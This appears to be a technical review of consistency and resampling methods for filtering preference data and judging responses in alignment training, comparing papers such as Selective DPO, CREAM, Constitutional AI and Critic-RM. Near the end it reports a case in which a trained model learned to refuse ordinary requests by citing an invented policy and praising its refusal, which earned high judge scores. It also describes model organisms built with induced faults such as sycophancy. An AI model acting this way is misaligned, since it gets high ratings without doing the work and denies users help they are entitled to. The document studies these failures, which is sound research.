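With a preference pair, the model has to reproduce a verdict instead of a text. The consistency score is the share of its sampled verdicts that match the label, with the two responses shown in both orders, and the filter keeps the pairs with high scores. The main experiments on labelled pairs use a similar score based on log-probabilities, which takes less compute. Their results conflict on whether to keep the high-scoring pairs.

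### What a low score can mean

A pair can get a low score for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response from the developer.

| Cause | Likely score | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Near 0, if the model can judge the pair | Check the label, then correct it or drop the pair |
| The responses are about equally good | Near 0.5 | Drop the pair, or train on a softer label |
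| The responses serve different values | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Decide whose judgement should count |
| The model cannot yet see the difference | Near 0.5, or near 0 if a surface feature misleads it | Teach the skill first, or save the pair for a stronger model |

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a pair that asks for the sum of an eight-digit and a fifteen-digit number. The chosen response is right and the rejected one is wrong. A model that can't do the sum might pick each response half the time, or it might always pick the one with more explanation. In the second case it would score near 0 on a good label, just as it would on a bad one. Conflicts of value are even harder to spot, because a model that always favours tact over bluntness gives the same verdict every time, and people disagree about such pairs.

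### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues argue that pairs beyond a model's ability do harm even when their labels are correct. Their score starts from the quantity inside the DPO loss, often called the implicit reward gap:

$$g = \beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]$$

Here $\Delta$ is again a response's gain in log-probability over the reference model, and $\sigma(g)$ acts as the model's probability that the label is right. Before preference training starts, the model is identical to its reference and every gap is zero, so the gaps are informative only after some training.

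1. Split the dataset into random halves and train a copy of the model on each half with DPO.
2. Do this for three different splits, which gives six copies.
3. Score each pair with the three copies that did not train on it, and average their losses, $-\log\sigma(g)$.
4. Drop the pairs with the highest loss, and train the original model on the rest, from easiest to hardest.

An undecided copy has a loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 in favour of the label lowers the loss to 0.13, and a gap of 2 against the label raises the loss to 2.13. The score therefore measures whether the model would agree with a label after learning from similar pairs. Resampled verdicts from the untrained model would measure something else, though the two measures probably overlap.

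Gao and colleagues tested their method, Selective DPO, on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with machine-made labels. They kept the easier half of the pairs. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model and measure | DPO on all pairs | DPO on the easier half |
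|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral 7B, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3 8B, length-controlled | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The advertised gain of 9–16% is in percentage points of raw win rate. Controlling for length reduces it by about a quarter for Mistral and a third for Llama, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. They also chose the 50% cutoff using earlier results on the same 805 instructions, although a different judge did the scoring then. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the gain was only 0.1 for Mistral and 0.3 for Llama.

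Gao and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the harm comes from difficulty rather than wrong labels. Different models learned the pairs in much the same order, but that would also happen if the pairs learned late were mislabelled, since a wrong label is hard for every model. In a better test, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. If most of those labels had been wrong, flipping them should have helped, but it did not. A sizeable minority could still have been wrong, because flipping them all corrects some labels and makes others wrong. In a more selective test on UltraFeedback, they flipped only the labels that conflicted with an outside reward model, and the win rate rose by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama.

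In the paper's examples from around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels look right and the tasks involve arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino. At the very top of the range, two of the three pairs shown have plainly bad labels. In one, the user asks for punctuation, and the chosen response adds it but then appends a long travel essay. Three pairs are weak evidence, but the examples suggest that the hard end of a dataset contains both difficult tasks and wrong labels, with the wrong labels concentrated at the extreme.

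The evidence for a link with ability comes from a test of Qwen models in three sizes. The best share of the smaller dataset to keep was 64% for the 3B-parameter model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. These figures are the peaks of parabolas fitted to the scores of ten runs per size, and the same outside reward model produced the scores, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The 7B model benefited less from the 3B model's ranking than from its own. If these results hold more widely, a filter tuned on a small model will throw away pairs that a larger one could use.

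The filter discards some useful pairs. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy was 30.4% after training on all pairs but 14.5% after training on the easier half, a drop that did not show up in its AlpacaEval win rate. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but Gao and colleagues also attribute it to the loss of mathematical pairs, which tend to be hard. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%.

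### Keeping the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They compute the same gap and keep the 10% of pairs where it is smallest. For any one model, the loss $-\log\sigma(g)$ falls as the gap $g$ rises, so the pairs with the smallest gaps are the pairs with the highest loss.

Qi and colleagues base their argument on how much a model learns from each pair. The gradient of the DPO loss carries a factor of $\sigma(-g)$, which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and 0.12 when the gap is 2, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes it. Difficulty filtering in reinforcement learning rests on the same argument, but it has an answer key to guarantee the labels, which preference data lacks. The factor also keeps growing as the gap falls below zero, and reaches 0.88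 at a gap of −2, where the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable and exclude them from the theory, but their rule sorts by the signed gap and therefore takes the most negative pairs first. If at least a tenth of a dataset has negative gaps, the rule selects only pairs that the scoring model ranks opposite to their labels.

| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
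|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | Largest gaps, 50–60% of the data | Smallest gaps, 10% of the data |
| Scoring model | Copies of the model to be trained, taught on the other half of the data | A different model that has already had preference training |
| Datasets | UltraFeedback and a 7,000-pair mixture | UltraFeedback and three others of 77,000 to 385,000 pairs |
| Main baselines | All pairs | All pairs, and other ways to pick 10% |
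| Judge on AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| Gain in win rate over all pairs | 10–16 points | 0.2–2.7 points |

Qi and colleagues report much smaller gains. Training on the hardest 10% of pairs raised the win rate by 0.8 to 2.0 points over training on a random 10%. With 805 instructions and a win rate near 18%, the standard error of a single result is about 1.4 points, so no single dataset is convincing, though the win rate rose on all four. On UltraFeedback, a random 10% of the pairs gave a slightly higher win rate (17.5%) than the whole set (16.8%), which suggests that most of the data was redundant for this model, regardless of how pairs were selected.

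They also trained reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with checked labels, so this evidence doesn't depend on a judge's taste. On the Skywork dataset, training on the hardest tenth of pairs gave 75.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 78.1% for the full set. The loss was much larger in the reasoning category, where accuracy fell from 83.5% with all pairs to 61.4% with the hardest tenth. Oddly, both rules can reduce a model's reasoning ability somewhat.

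Qi and colleagues include Selective DPO among their baselines. It produced slightly more accurate reward models than random selection on all four datasets, but its win rates on AlpacaEval were mostly no better. This was not a fair test of the method. Qi and colleagues limited it to 10% of the data, although Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few easy pairs gives poor results. They also describe it as choosing pairs with a large margin and low uncertainty in a reward model, which is not the procedure Gao and colleagues published.

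One possible way to reconcile the two papers is that pairs at both ends of the scale make poor training data. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on different shares of SHP, a dataset of human preferences. The hardest 5% of pairs gave 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10% and 68.8% for a random 10%. Five per cent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data seems unlikely to explain the low accuracy. The hardest pairs may be the mislabelled ones, as the examples printed in the other paper suggest.

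The choice of scoring model may matter too. Gao and colleagues scored pairs with model copies trained on the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that departs from the pattern of the other labels. Qi and colleagues' scorer learned its preferences from other data, so a small gap may mark something its training did not cover, which could be worth learning. However, both papers report that different models rank pairs similarly, which counts against this explanation. The obvious test would be to run both rules on one model and one dataset, selecting equal shares of the pairs, but nobody seems to have done this. For now, there is fairly good evidence for removing the very hardest pairs, but not for keeping only the easiest.

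### Removing a pair or flipping its label

Once a filter has flagged a pair, a developer can remove it or swap the labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, mainly by training Llama-3 8B with DPO. GPT-4o compared each resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data, and a separate reward model scored each answer. The table shows average reward-model scores for three ways of finding bad pairs.

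| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Vote of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
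| Vote of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs worked better than flipping their labels in 11 of the 12 comparisons. To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs in HelpSteer2 that the vote had flagged. Many had prompts that gave too little to work with, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no products attached. Flipping the label gains nothing when both answers are poor, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

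The reward-gap method is the closest of these to a consistency filter. It trains eight reward models on the dataset with different random seeds, averages their reward gaps for each pair, and flags the pairs with the lowest averages. Removing those pairs improved the score slightly on three datasets and lowered it on UltraFeedback, even though Yeh and Li report the best result from four cutoffs. On UltraFeedback, the score fell further as they removed more pairs, reaching 3.73 at 40%. Gao and colleagues saw their largest gains on the same dataset by removing half of it. But they scored each pair with models that had not trained on it, whereas Yeh and Li's reward models trained on the same labels they were used to check and may have fitted some of the errors.

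The vote instead uses six public reward models built by other people, and flags a pair when more than half of them prefer the rejected response. It was the best method on all four datasets by average reward, and its advantage held in most tests with other base models and training algorithms. Yeh and Li credit the diversity of the judges, which resampling a single model cannot provide. For example, when both responses are harmful, a single judge still has to pick one, so it keeps the pair about half the time.

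However, labels may not fully explain the results. A method that ignores labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags scored 6.72, 4.00, 7.03 and 6.52, which beats removal by reward gap on three datasets and nearly equals it on the fourth. Some results are also hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models disputed cut the score to 3.27, while removing every pair that a majority disputed, which includes those same pairs, raised it to 8.48.

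The measurements also have problems. The GPT-4o filter uses the same model and prompt as the GPT-4o judge, so the filter could have selected pairs that suit the judge. This did not help much, since that filter won or tied only 49% and 47% of comparisons on two datasets. The reward model used for scoring is not one of the six that vote, but public reward models may score responses similarly. The win rate counts ties as wins, so a model no better than the original would usually get more than 50%. Yeh and Li did find strong agreement between GPT-4o and human raters on a sample of 50 prompts. They also point out that, without known labels, nobody can tell how many good pairs each method discards.

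### Pairs that the model labels itself

Some methods don't use the original labels. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to a prompt, ranks them itself, trains on the best and worst as a preference pair, and repeats with the updated model. Prasad and colleagues use a related method for mathematics, choosing pairs by vote over final answers. Open-ended responses have no final answers to count, so the remaining option is to check whether the model's different judgements agree.

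Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the current model with its own previous version. For each prompt, the current model writes five responses, and both versions rank them by implicit reward. Five responses give ten possible comparisons. If the two versions order eight of them the same way, the prompt's consistency is 0.8. The method averages this over all prompts to get a single rate $C$ for the round, and then trains on every pair with a softened label:

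$$\mathcal{L} = -C\log\sigma(g) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-g)$$

The first term is the DPO loss for the model's own label, and the second is the loss for the reverse label. The sum is smallest when $\sigma(g) = C$. With $C = 0.8$, training stops widening the gap once it reaches $\log 4$, or about 1.4, whereas plain DPO always rewards a wider gap. So CREAM limits the model's confidence in its rankings, but it does not filter pairs. It softens the labels by the same amount whether the two versions agree completely on a prompt or disagree completely.

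Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics tests with known answers, which is better evidence than a win rate. Llama-3 8B started at an average of 80.2%. Plain self-rewarding raised its average to 81.0% after one round, but by the fifth round it had fallen to 68.6%. With CREAM, the average peaked at 83.7% in the third round and was still 82.7% after the fifth. With the weaker Llama-2, two rounds of plain self-rewarding cut accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%.

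The softened labels clearly prevented a collapse, but it is less clear whether agreement identified good labels. The paper gives a starting agreement rate of 0.39, so the two versions agreed less often than they would by chance. This first comparison is awkward because the initial model has no earlier reference, and the method ranks by its plain log-probability instead. Taken at face value, a rate of 0.39 puts more weight on the reversed label than on the model's own, yet accuracy rose by 1.5 points in that round. In later rounds the rate was between 0.81 and 0.92, but the model's rankings matched the true labels no more than about 70% of the time. Successive versions of a model share most of their mistakes, and training the second on the first's rankings makes them more alike.

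The method in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement within a single version of the model. A model trained with DPO can judge a pair in two ways, either through a prompt asking which response is better or through the gap between its implicit rewards for the two responses. In plain self-rewarding with Mistral 7B, the two judgments disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs. The prompted judge was close to guessing, since it was right only about half the time on RewardBench, and a guess will disagree with any other judgment about half the time.

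Zhou and colleagues respond by training the two judges towards each other. They average the prompted verdict over two wordings and both orders of the responses. When either judge is more than 70% confident, an extra loss pulls the other towards it. Preference training then uses only pairs on which the two judges agree, a consistency filter that updates at every step.

Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Plain self-rewarding ended where it began, at 10.7%, and training with an outside reward model reached 15.9%. The average response also doubled in length, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 36%, so the improvement is mainly in judge models' ratings. When the researchers repeated the last round without preference training on the agreed pairs, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.4%. The agreed pairs therefore account for perhaps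 2.5 points of that round's 6.4-point gain.

RewardBench gives some independent support, because labels on which the two judges agreed were correct more often than either judge's labels overall. This is roughly what one would expect from two imperfect judges whose errors only partly overlap. Training them to agree could increase that overlap, because one judge's confident mistake becomes a training target for the other. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, accuracy on the agreed pairs rose over the rounds, so this had not happened by the third round.

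*SPA* (Self-Priority Alignment, 2025) adapts the idea to conflicts between trustworthiness and helpfulness. The model writes responses, then rates and revises them itself, and the method discards cases where the ratings are inconsistent or vary too much. It ranks the remaining responses by trustworthiness and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Training gives more weight to confident judgements with large gaps between responses. Because the order of the two values is fixed in advance, a clash between them no longer looks like noise in the labels. But the model still supplies the ratings, so if it consistently misjudged what is safe, those ratings would pass the consistency check.

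### Pairs built from repeated claims

Resampling can directly create preference labels for factual accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) split each long response into separate claims and turned each claim into a question. They had the model answer every question many times and scored each claim by how much the answers agreed. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they labeled the one with the higher average score as chosen, then trained on these pairs with DPO. When Llama-2 models trained this way wrote about topics outside the training set, a larger share of their claims were correct. The researchers measured this against reference texts rather than by a judge's preferences.

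This use of consistency has a clearer justification than the others. A model tends to give a different birth year each time when it is inventing one, but repeats a year it has learned. Repetition is therefore a direct sign of whether the model has any basis for the claim. However, a popular myth would score as well as a fact. The score may also favour responses that stick to well-known facts, much as Becker and colleagues' filter on demonstrations made their model more accurate but less informative. Most other qualities that developers want from a response, such as tact, candour and good judgement about a dangerous request, don't break down into claims that a model can check one at a time.

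## Does resampling pick out better critiques and judgements from a written constitution?

Tact and good judgement about dangerous requests have no reference answers, but a developer can write principles for them and have a model apply those principles. Resampling then measures how consistently the model applies each principle. In the experiments so far, combining several judgements has changed results slightly, for better or worse depending on the judge. Methods that check judgements against outside labels have produced larger improvements.

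### Where resampling could enter Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles and started from a model trained only to be helpful.

1. The model answers a prompt that tries to provoke harmful behaviour. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
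2. The model critiques its answer under a randomly drawn principle. Here it objects that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads both, together with a randomly drawn principle, and picks the better one.
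6. These labels, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

Resampling could enter at three of these steps.

| Step | What to repeat | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Critiques of one answer under one principle | Naming the same fault |
| Revision | Rewrites based on one critique | Making the same choice, such as refusing or answering in part |
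| Comparison label | Verdicts on one pair under one principle, in both orders | Picking the same response |

The principle has to stay fixed during resampling. Otherwise one critique may object to a breach of privacy and another to an insult, and both may be right. Bai and colleagues deliberately varied the principle from one label to the next and found that this made the reward model more robust.

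Filtering critiques to get better revisions looks the least promising. Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. They also had models rewrite answers without a critique. Small models did worse this way, but large models' revisions scored almost the same for harmlessness. Since removing the critiques changed so little for large models, choosing better ones probably won't improve their revisions much. The quality of a critique matters more when the critique is the training target, as it is for a model that will judge other models.

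### How confident a label should be

For the comparison labels, Bai and colleagues converted the feedback model's probabilities for the two responses into soft labels, such as 0.7 for response A and 0.3 for response B. These worked much better than hard labels of 1 and 0. They suspect this is because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, meaning responses given a probability of 0.7 were right about 70% of the time.

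Written reasoning removed this advantage. The reasoning usually named a winner, so the probability of the final answer was close to 0 or 1 even on doubtful pairs. A label that reflects the model's overall uncertainty has to average over the rationales $z$ that it might write:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(A \mid x, z_i)$$

A single sample supplies one term of this average. Bai and colleagues recognised that a soft label would require several rationales, but they chose a fix that needed less compute. They clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest limit. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 helped slightly, and 0.4 to 0.6 helped more. Without clamping, the final model learned to give more extreme responses.

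The range matters because, as with CREAM's softened labels, the target $t$ sets the best gap between the two responses' scores, at $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$. That gap is 4.6 for a target of 0.99 but only 0.41 for a target of 0.6. Clamping therefore limits the harm from a confident mistake, but it also turns almost every label into 0.4 or 0.6, so clear and doubtful cases look the same. Labels based on resampling would keep them distinct, with a gap of 2.2 when nine out of ten verdicts match and no gap when the verdicts split evenly.

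Bai and colleagues separately tested whether models could pick the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses. On 438 comparisons, averaging the probabilities from five rationales gave a small improvement over using one.

### When averaging made judgements worse

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result. They had Google's PaLM 2 models choose the better of two summaries and measured how often the choice matched a human label.

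The order of the summaries affected the models' choices. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest model reversed its preference on 18% of pairs by choosing the same position both times, and the smallest did so on 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first position, and the smallest the second. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

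They then sampled 16 rationales per pair, again in both orders, and averaged the resulting probabilities.

| Rationales per pair | Temperature | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 3,000 to 4,000 test pairs the standard error of each figure is only about 0.7 points. Noise in the human labels is also unlikely to be the main cause, since the researchers kept only pairs that the raters were confident about.

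Lee and colleagues suspect that higher temperatures produce worse rationales. In one example, two summaries describe a post about adopted kittens with a parasite, and only the first includes the disease's name. A rationale sampled at temperature 1.0 wrongly attributed the name to the second. But the experiment changed the temperature and the number of rationales together and never tested one rationale alone above temperature 0, so averaging may have helped while the higher temperature did more harm. Using four rationales instead of 16 changed the results by at most 0.4 points, which suggests that little sampling noise was left to remove and that the remaining errors were ones the model tended to make at that temperature.

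Liu, Wang and colleagues made the missing comparison in a later paper, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). They tested several judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, most of which test whether a judge picks the best response.

| Judge | One judgement, temperature 0 | One judgement, temperature 0.5 | Eight judgements combined, temperature 0.5 |
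|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| CLoud (writes a critique, then a score) | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| New method, first training stage | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 |
| New method, both stages | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 |

Random sampling made every judge worse, and combining eight judgements recovered the loss or slightly more, except that the baseline judge still finished just below its score at temperature 0. Lee and colleagues saw a stronger version of this shortfall. The best judge reached 71.0 with 32 judgements, 1.1 points above its single judgement at temperature 0. Measured against one random sample, the gain would have been 3.1 points.

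None of these tests evaluates filtering, because the researchers combined the judgements and kept every pair. Lee and colleagues do not report whether labels were more accurate on pairs where all 16 rationales agreed. The level of agreement could still indicate which labels are more reliable, even if averaging does not improve the labels overall.

It is also unclear how much a few points of label accuracy matter. Lee and colleagues used different prompts to produce two sets of labels, which agreed with humans 76.1% and 78.0% of the time, and trained a summariser on each. Human raters preferred the summariser trained on the more accurate labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. Yet its reward model matched human preferences less often than the other summariser's reward model did (74.2% against 77.9%).

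### Keeping critiques that lead to the right verdict

Some methods sample critiques repeatedly but decide what to keep by an outside check. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, start with preference pairs labelled mostly by people, along with mathematics problems where one solution is correct. Their method, Critic-RM, has a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write ten critiques of each response, each with a score $s$ from 1 to 10. It keeps a pair only if the chosen response has the higher average:

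$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{+} > \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{-}$$

This tests the critiques of a pair as a group, so a bad critique can survive if the others outweigh it. The same model therefore either summarises the critiques or rates them and keeps the top two, with no outside check on this second step. Yu and colleagues then train one model both to write critiques and to predict a reward from the response and its critique.

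On RewardBench, Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with ratings, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference pairs. The largest gain was in safety, from 83.8% to about 94%. Accuracy fell without the label filter. The critiques also improved. On a test of finding errors in answers to reasoning problems, the untrained Llama model scored 80.8 and both versions of Critic-RM scored about 88.

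Repeated sampling after training added much less. Averaging the rewards from 32 critiques raised the scores of the two versions of Critic-RM by 0.9 and 0.5 points. Yu and colleagues also list a gain from 88.3% to 88.7% with 32 samples for the Self-Taught Evaluator, a judge trained on synthetic preference pairs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues' method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, uses a filter that reverses the usual preference for consistency. The judge writes its own principles for each question, critiques the responses and scores them. The first training stage, rejective fine-tuning, samples several judgements per question and discards any that fail to give the labelled best response the highest score. It also discards questions on which every judgement was correct, because they are too easy.

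| Sampled judgements | Consistency filter (at least 8 agree) | Rejective fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 right | Keeps the label | Drops the question as too easy |
| 6 right, 4 wrong | Drops the question | Keeps the 6 right judgements |
| 10 wrong | Keeps the wrong label | Drops all 10 judgements |

The two filters give opposite results in all three cases. Like difficulty filtering in reinforcement learning, rejective fine-tuning relies on an outside label. To cover questions that the judge rarely gets right, the researchers also sampled one judgement per question with the correct answer included in the prompt. With this hint, the judge sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

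In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards judgements that pick the labelled best response. The full method scored 69.9 on the four benchmarks, and 68.7 without the filtered judgements from the first stage. The first stage alone scored 68.8, which fell to 68.0 without the hinted judgements, 67.4 without the unhinted ones, and 66.1 without either. The selected judgements helped in these tests, but none of the tests isolates the effect of dropping questions with only correct judgements.

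The paper also compares agreement with a separate model trained on the labels to predict whether a judgement is correct. Combining all 32 judgements scored 71.0, while using only the one this model rated highest scored 71.5. Combining the 16 highest-rated judgements scored 72.8, so agreement was most useful after the model had removed the lower-rated half.

A correct verdict can still rest on a bad critique. A judge might choose the safer response because it is longer and still pass every filter based on verdicts. *EnGRICH* (2026) also evaluates the critique. It turns the feedback that people wrote about a pair of responses into a checklist of three to seven points, splits the model's critique into separate claims, and matches those claims to the checklist. A similar test could select constitutional critiques, though people would first have to write the feedback.

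Developers can also train a judge to be consistent. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first teaches a judge to follow an explicit rubric, then to ignore features such as answer order and length. A final stage rewards the judge for reaching the same conclusion whether it scores answers separately or compares them. On a test set labelled by people, agreement with the labels was 69.6% for the original model, 74.5% after training without the final stage, and 76.8% with it. The final stage also uses labelled examples, so the gain may not come from consistency alone.

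### Minimum, mean and majority

A developer who scores each response several times needs a rule for combining the scores. The table compares three rules for a filter that requires a score of at least 7 out of 10: the lowest score must reach 7, the average must reach 7, or most of the scores must reach 7.

| Five scores for one response | Minimum | Mean | Scores of 7 or more | Which rules keep it |
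|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 4 of 5 | Majority only |
| 10, 10, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 7.6 | 2 of 5 | Mean only |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 5 of 5 | All three |

The majority rule ignores how bad the one low score was, while under the mean, two high scores can outweigh three fairly low ones. Critic-RM uses the mean, and Self-Principled Critique Tuning adds up the scores, which gives the same ranking of responses.

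The minimum suits principles where missing even one violation would be serious. If a judge notices a real fault in only 40% of its runs, the response passes a five-run minimum 8% of the time ($0.6^5$) and a five-run majority 68% of the time. But the minimum also discards good data. A good response that the judge wrongly fails in 10% of its runs passes a five-run minimum with probability 0.59 and a ten-run minimum with probability 0.35. Extra runs make the mean and the majority more precise, but they make the minimum stricter, so a developer who uses the minimum changes the standard by changing the number of runs.

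### A consistent misreading and an ambiguous principle

Suppose a constitution contains the principle "Do not assist with crime". A user asks how to report an employer's tax fraud anonymously. One response explains how, and the other declines. In nine of ten samples, the judge prefers the refusal because the request mentions a crime. This misreads the principle, since reporting fraud does not assist with it, but the label has a consistency score of 0.9 and passes the filter.

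Another principle is "Respect people's privacy". A user wants to know whether a prospective landlord has been sued. One response explains how to search public court records, and the other declines. The judge picks each response five times out of ten, because the principle does not cover information that is already public. The filter had already kept a wrong label, and now it drops this pair, which is evidence that the constitution needs another sentence.

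The misreading will recur whenever a request mentions a crime, so its errors may well push the model in the same direction and add up, as the length-based errors did in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues. Resampling cannot reveal the misreading, but people can find it by reading a sample of the confident labels or watching what the trained model does. Bai and colleagues had a related problem when they trained their models too much, and the models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

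An even split needs more investigation, because an ambiguous principle is only one possible cause. A judge that always picks the first response also splits evenly across the two orders, but its verdict reverses when the order changes. An ambiguous principle should produce mixed verdicts in both orders. The developer can then write two clearer versions of the principle, one that permits searches of public records and one that forbids them, and resample under each. If the verdicts under the two versions strongly favor opposite responses, the original wording was the problem, and a person has to decide which version is right. If the verdicts stay near five to five, the responses may be equally good, or the judge may be unable to apply the principle.

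Ten samples on a single pair are weak evidence, since a judge with no preference still splits 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Recording which principle produced each label and looking for principles with many split verdicts would be more reliable. Constitutional AI already draws one principle per comparison, so this would add little work beyond the resampling. Critic-RM and Self-Principled Critique Tuning average or filter out variation between judgements, and neither uses it to revise written principles.

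### Training against judges that reason

Some newer methods teach models to reason about written rules. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training OpenAI's o-series models on the text of its safety specifications so that they identify the relevant rules before answering. Reasoning models can also serve as judges during training, and one might expect a longer rationale to make their verdicts more trustworthy.

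In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges to match its scores, used those judges to reward other models in reinforcement learning, and had the reference judge grade the results. Models rewarded by judges that scored without reasoning soon earned nearly perfect rewards, but their grades from the reference judge fell. When the smaller judges imitated the reference judge's reasoning, both rewards and grades rose.

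The high grades were misleading. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, by citing an invented policy that prohibited them, and then to add a note praising its refusal. The researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target it, but the judge still gave high scores. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark by comparing pairs of answers. The Llama model scored 89.6% on that benchmark's creative writing tasks, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

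Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set did not predict how training would turn out. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but no reasoning agreed with the reference judge more closely (0.897, where 1 is perfect) than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.859). But the reference judge gave poor grades to models trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and high grades to useless answers from the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter one. Resampling would probably not have exposed the problem, because the trick that earned those high grades worked across different judges, instructions and scoring formats.

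Filtering a fixed dataset once puts far less optimization pressure on the judge than training a model against its scores, because no model is learning what earns a high score. The risk that a model learns to exploit the judge grows if the same judge then filters new responses from the updated model.

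## When does training on consistent outputs entrench misbehaviour?

Training a model on its own consistent outputs is most likely to entrench a fault when the model already shows it on the prompts that supply the training data. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by giving open models known faults and then training them for consistency. Two of the faults mostly shrank, but sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the runs. Other researchers have used consistency training to reduce sycophancy, but they started with models that mostly behaved well and took the training targets from prompts that contained no opinion to agree with.

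### Giving models a fault on purpose

Researchers can study a fault under controlled conditions by training a model to have it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. Africa and Mani induced four faults in five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each combination of fault and model. They also induced the faults in two 70-billion-parameter models, with one seed per combination, for a total of 108 model organisms. Each experiment had three phases.

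1. Fine-tune a model on examples that induce the fault, and measure how often it misbehaves.
2. Have the faulty model respond to new prompts, and turn its responses into pseudo-labels with a consistency method.
3. Fine-tune the faulty model on the pseudo-labels, and measure the fault again.

In the paper's worked example, the second phase produces 500 prompts with pseudo-labels. Two of the seven methods skip the pseudo-labels and train the model directly to process two versions of a prompt the same way.

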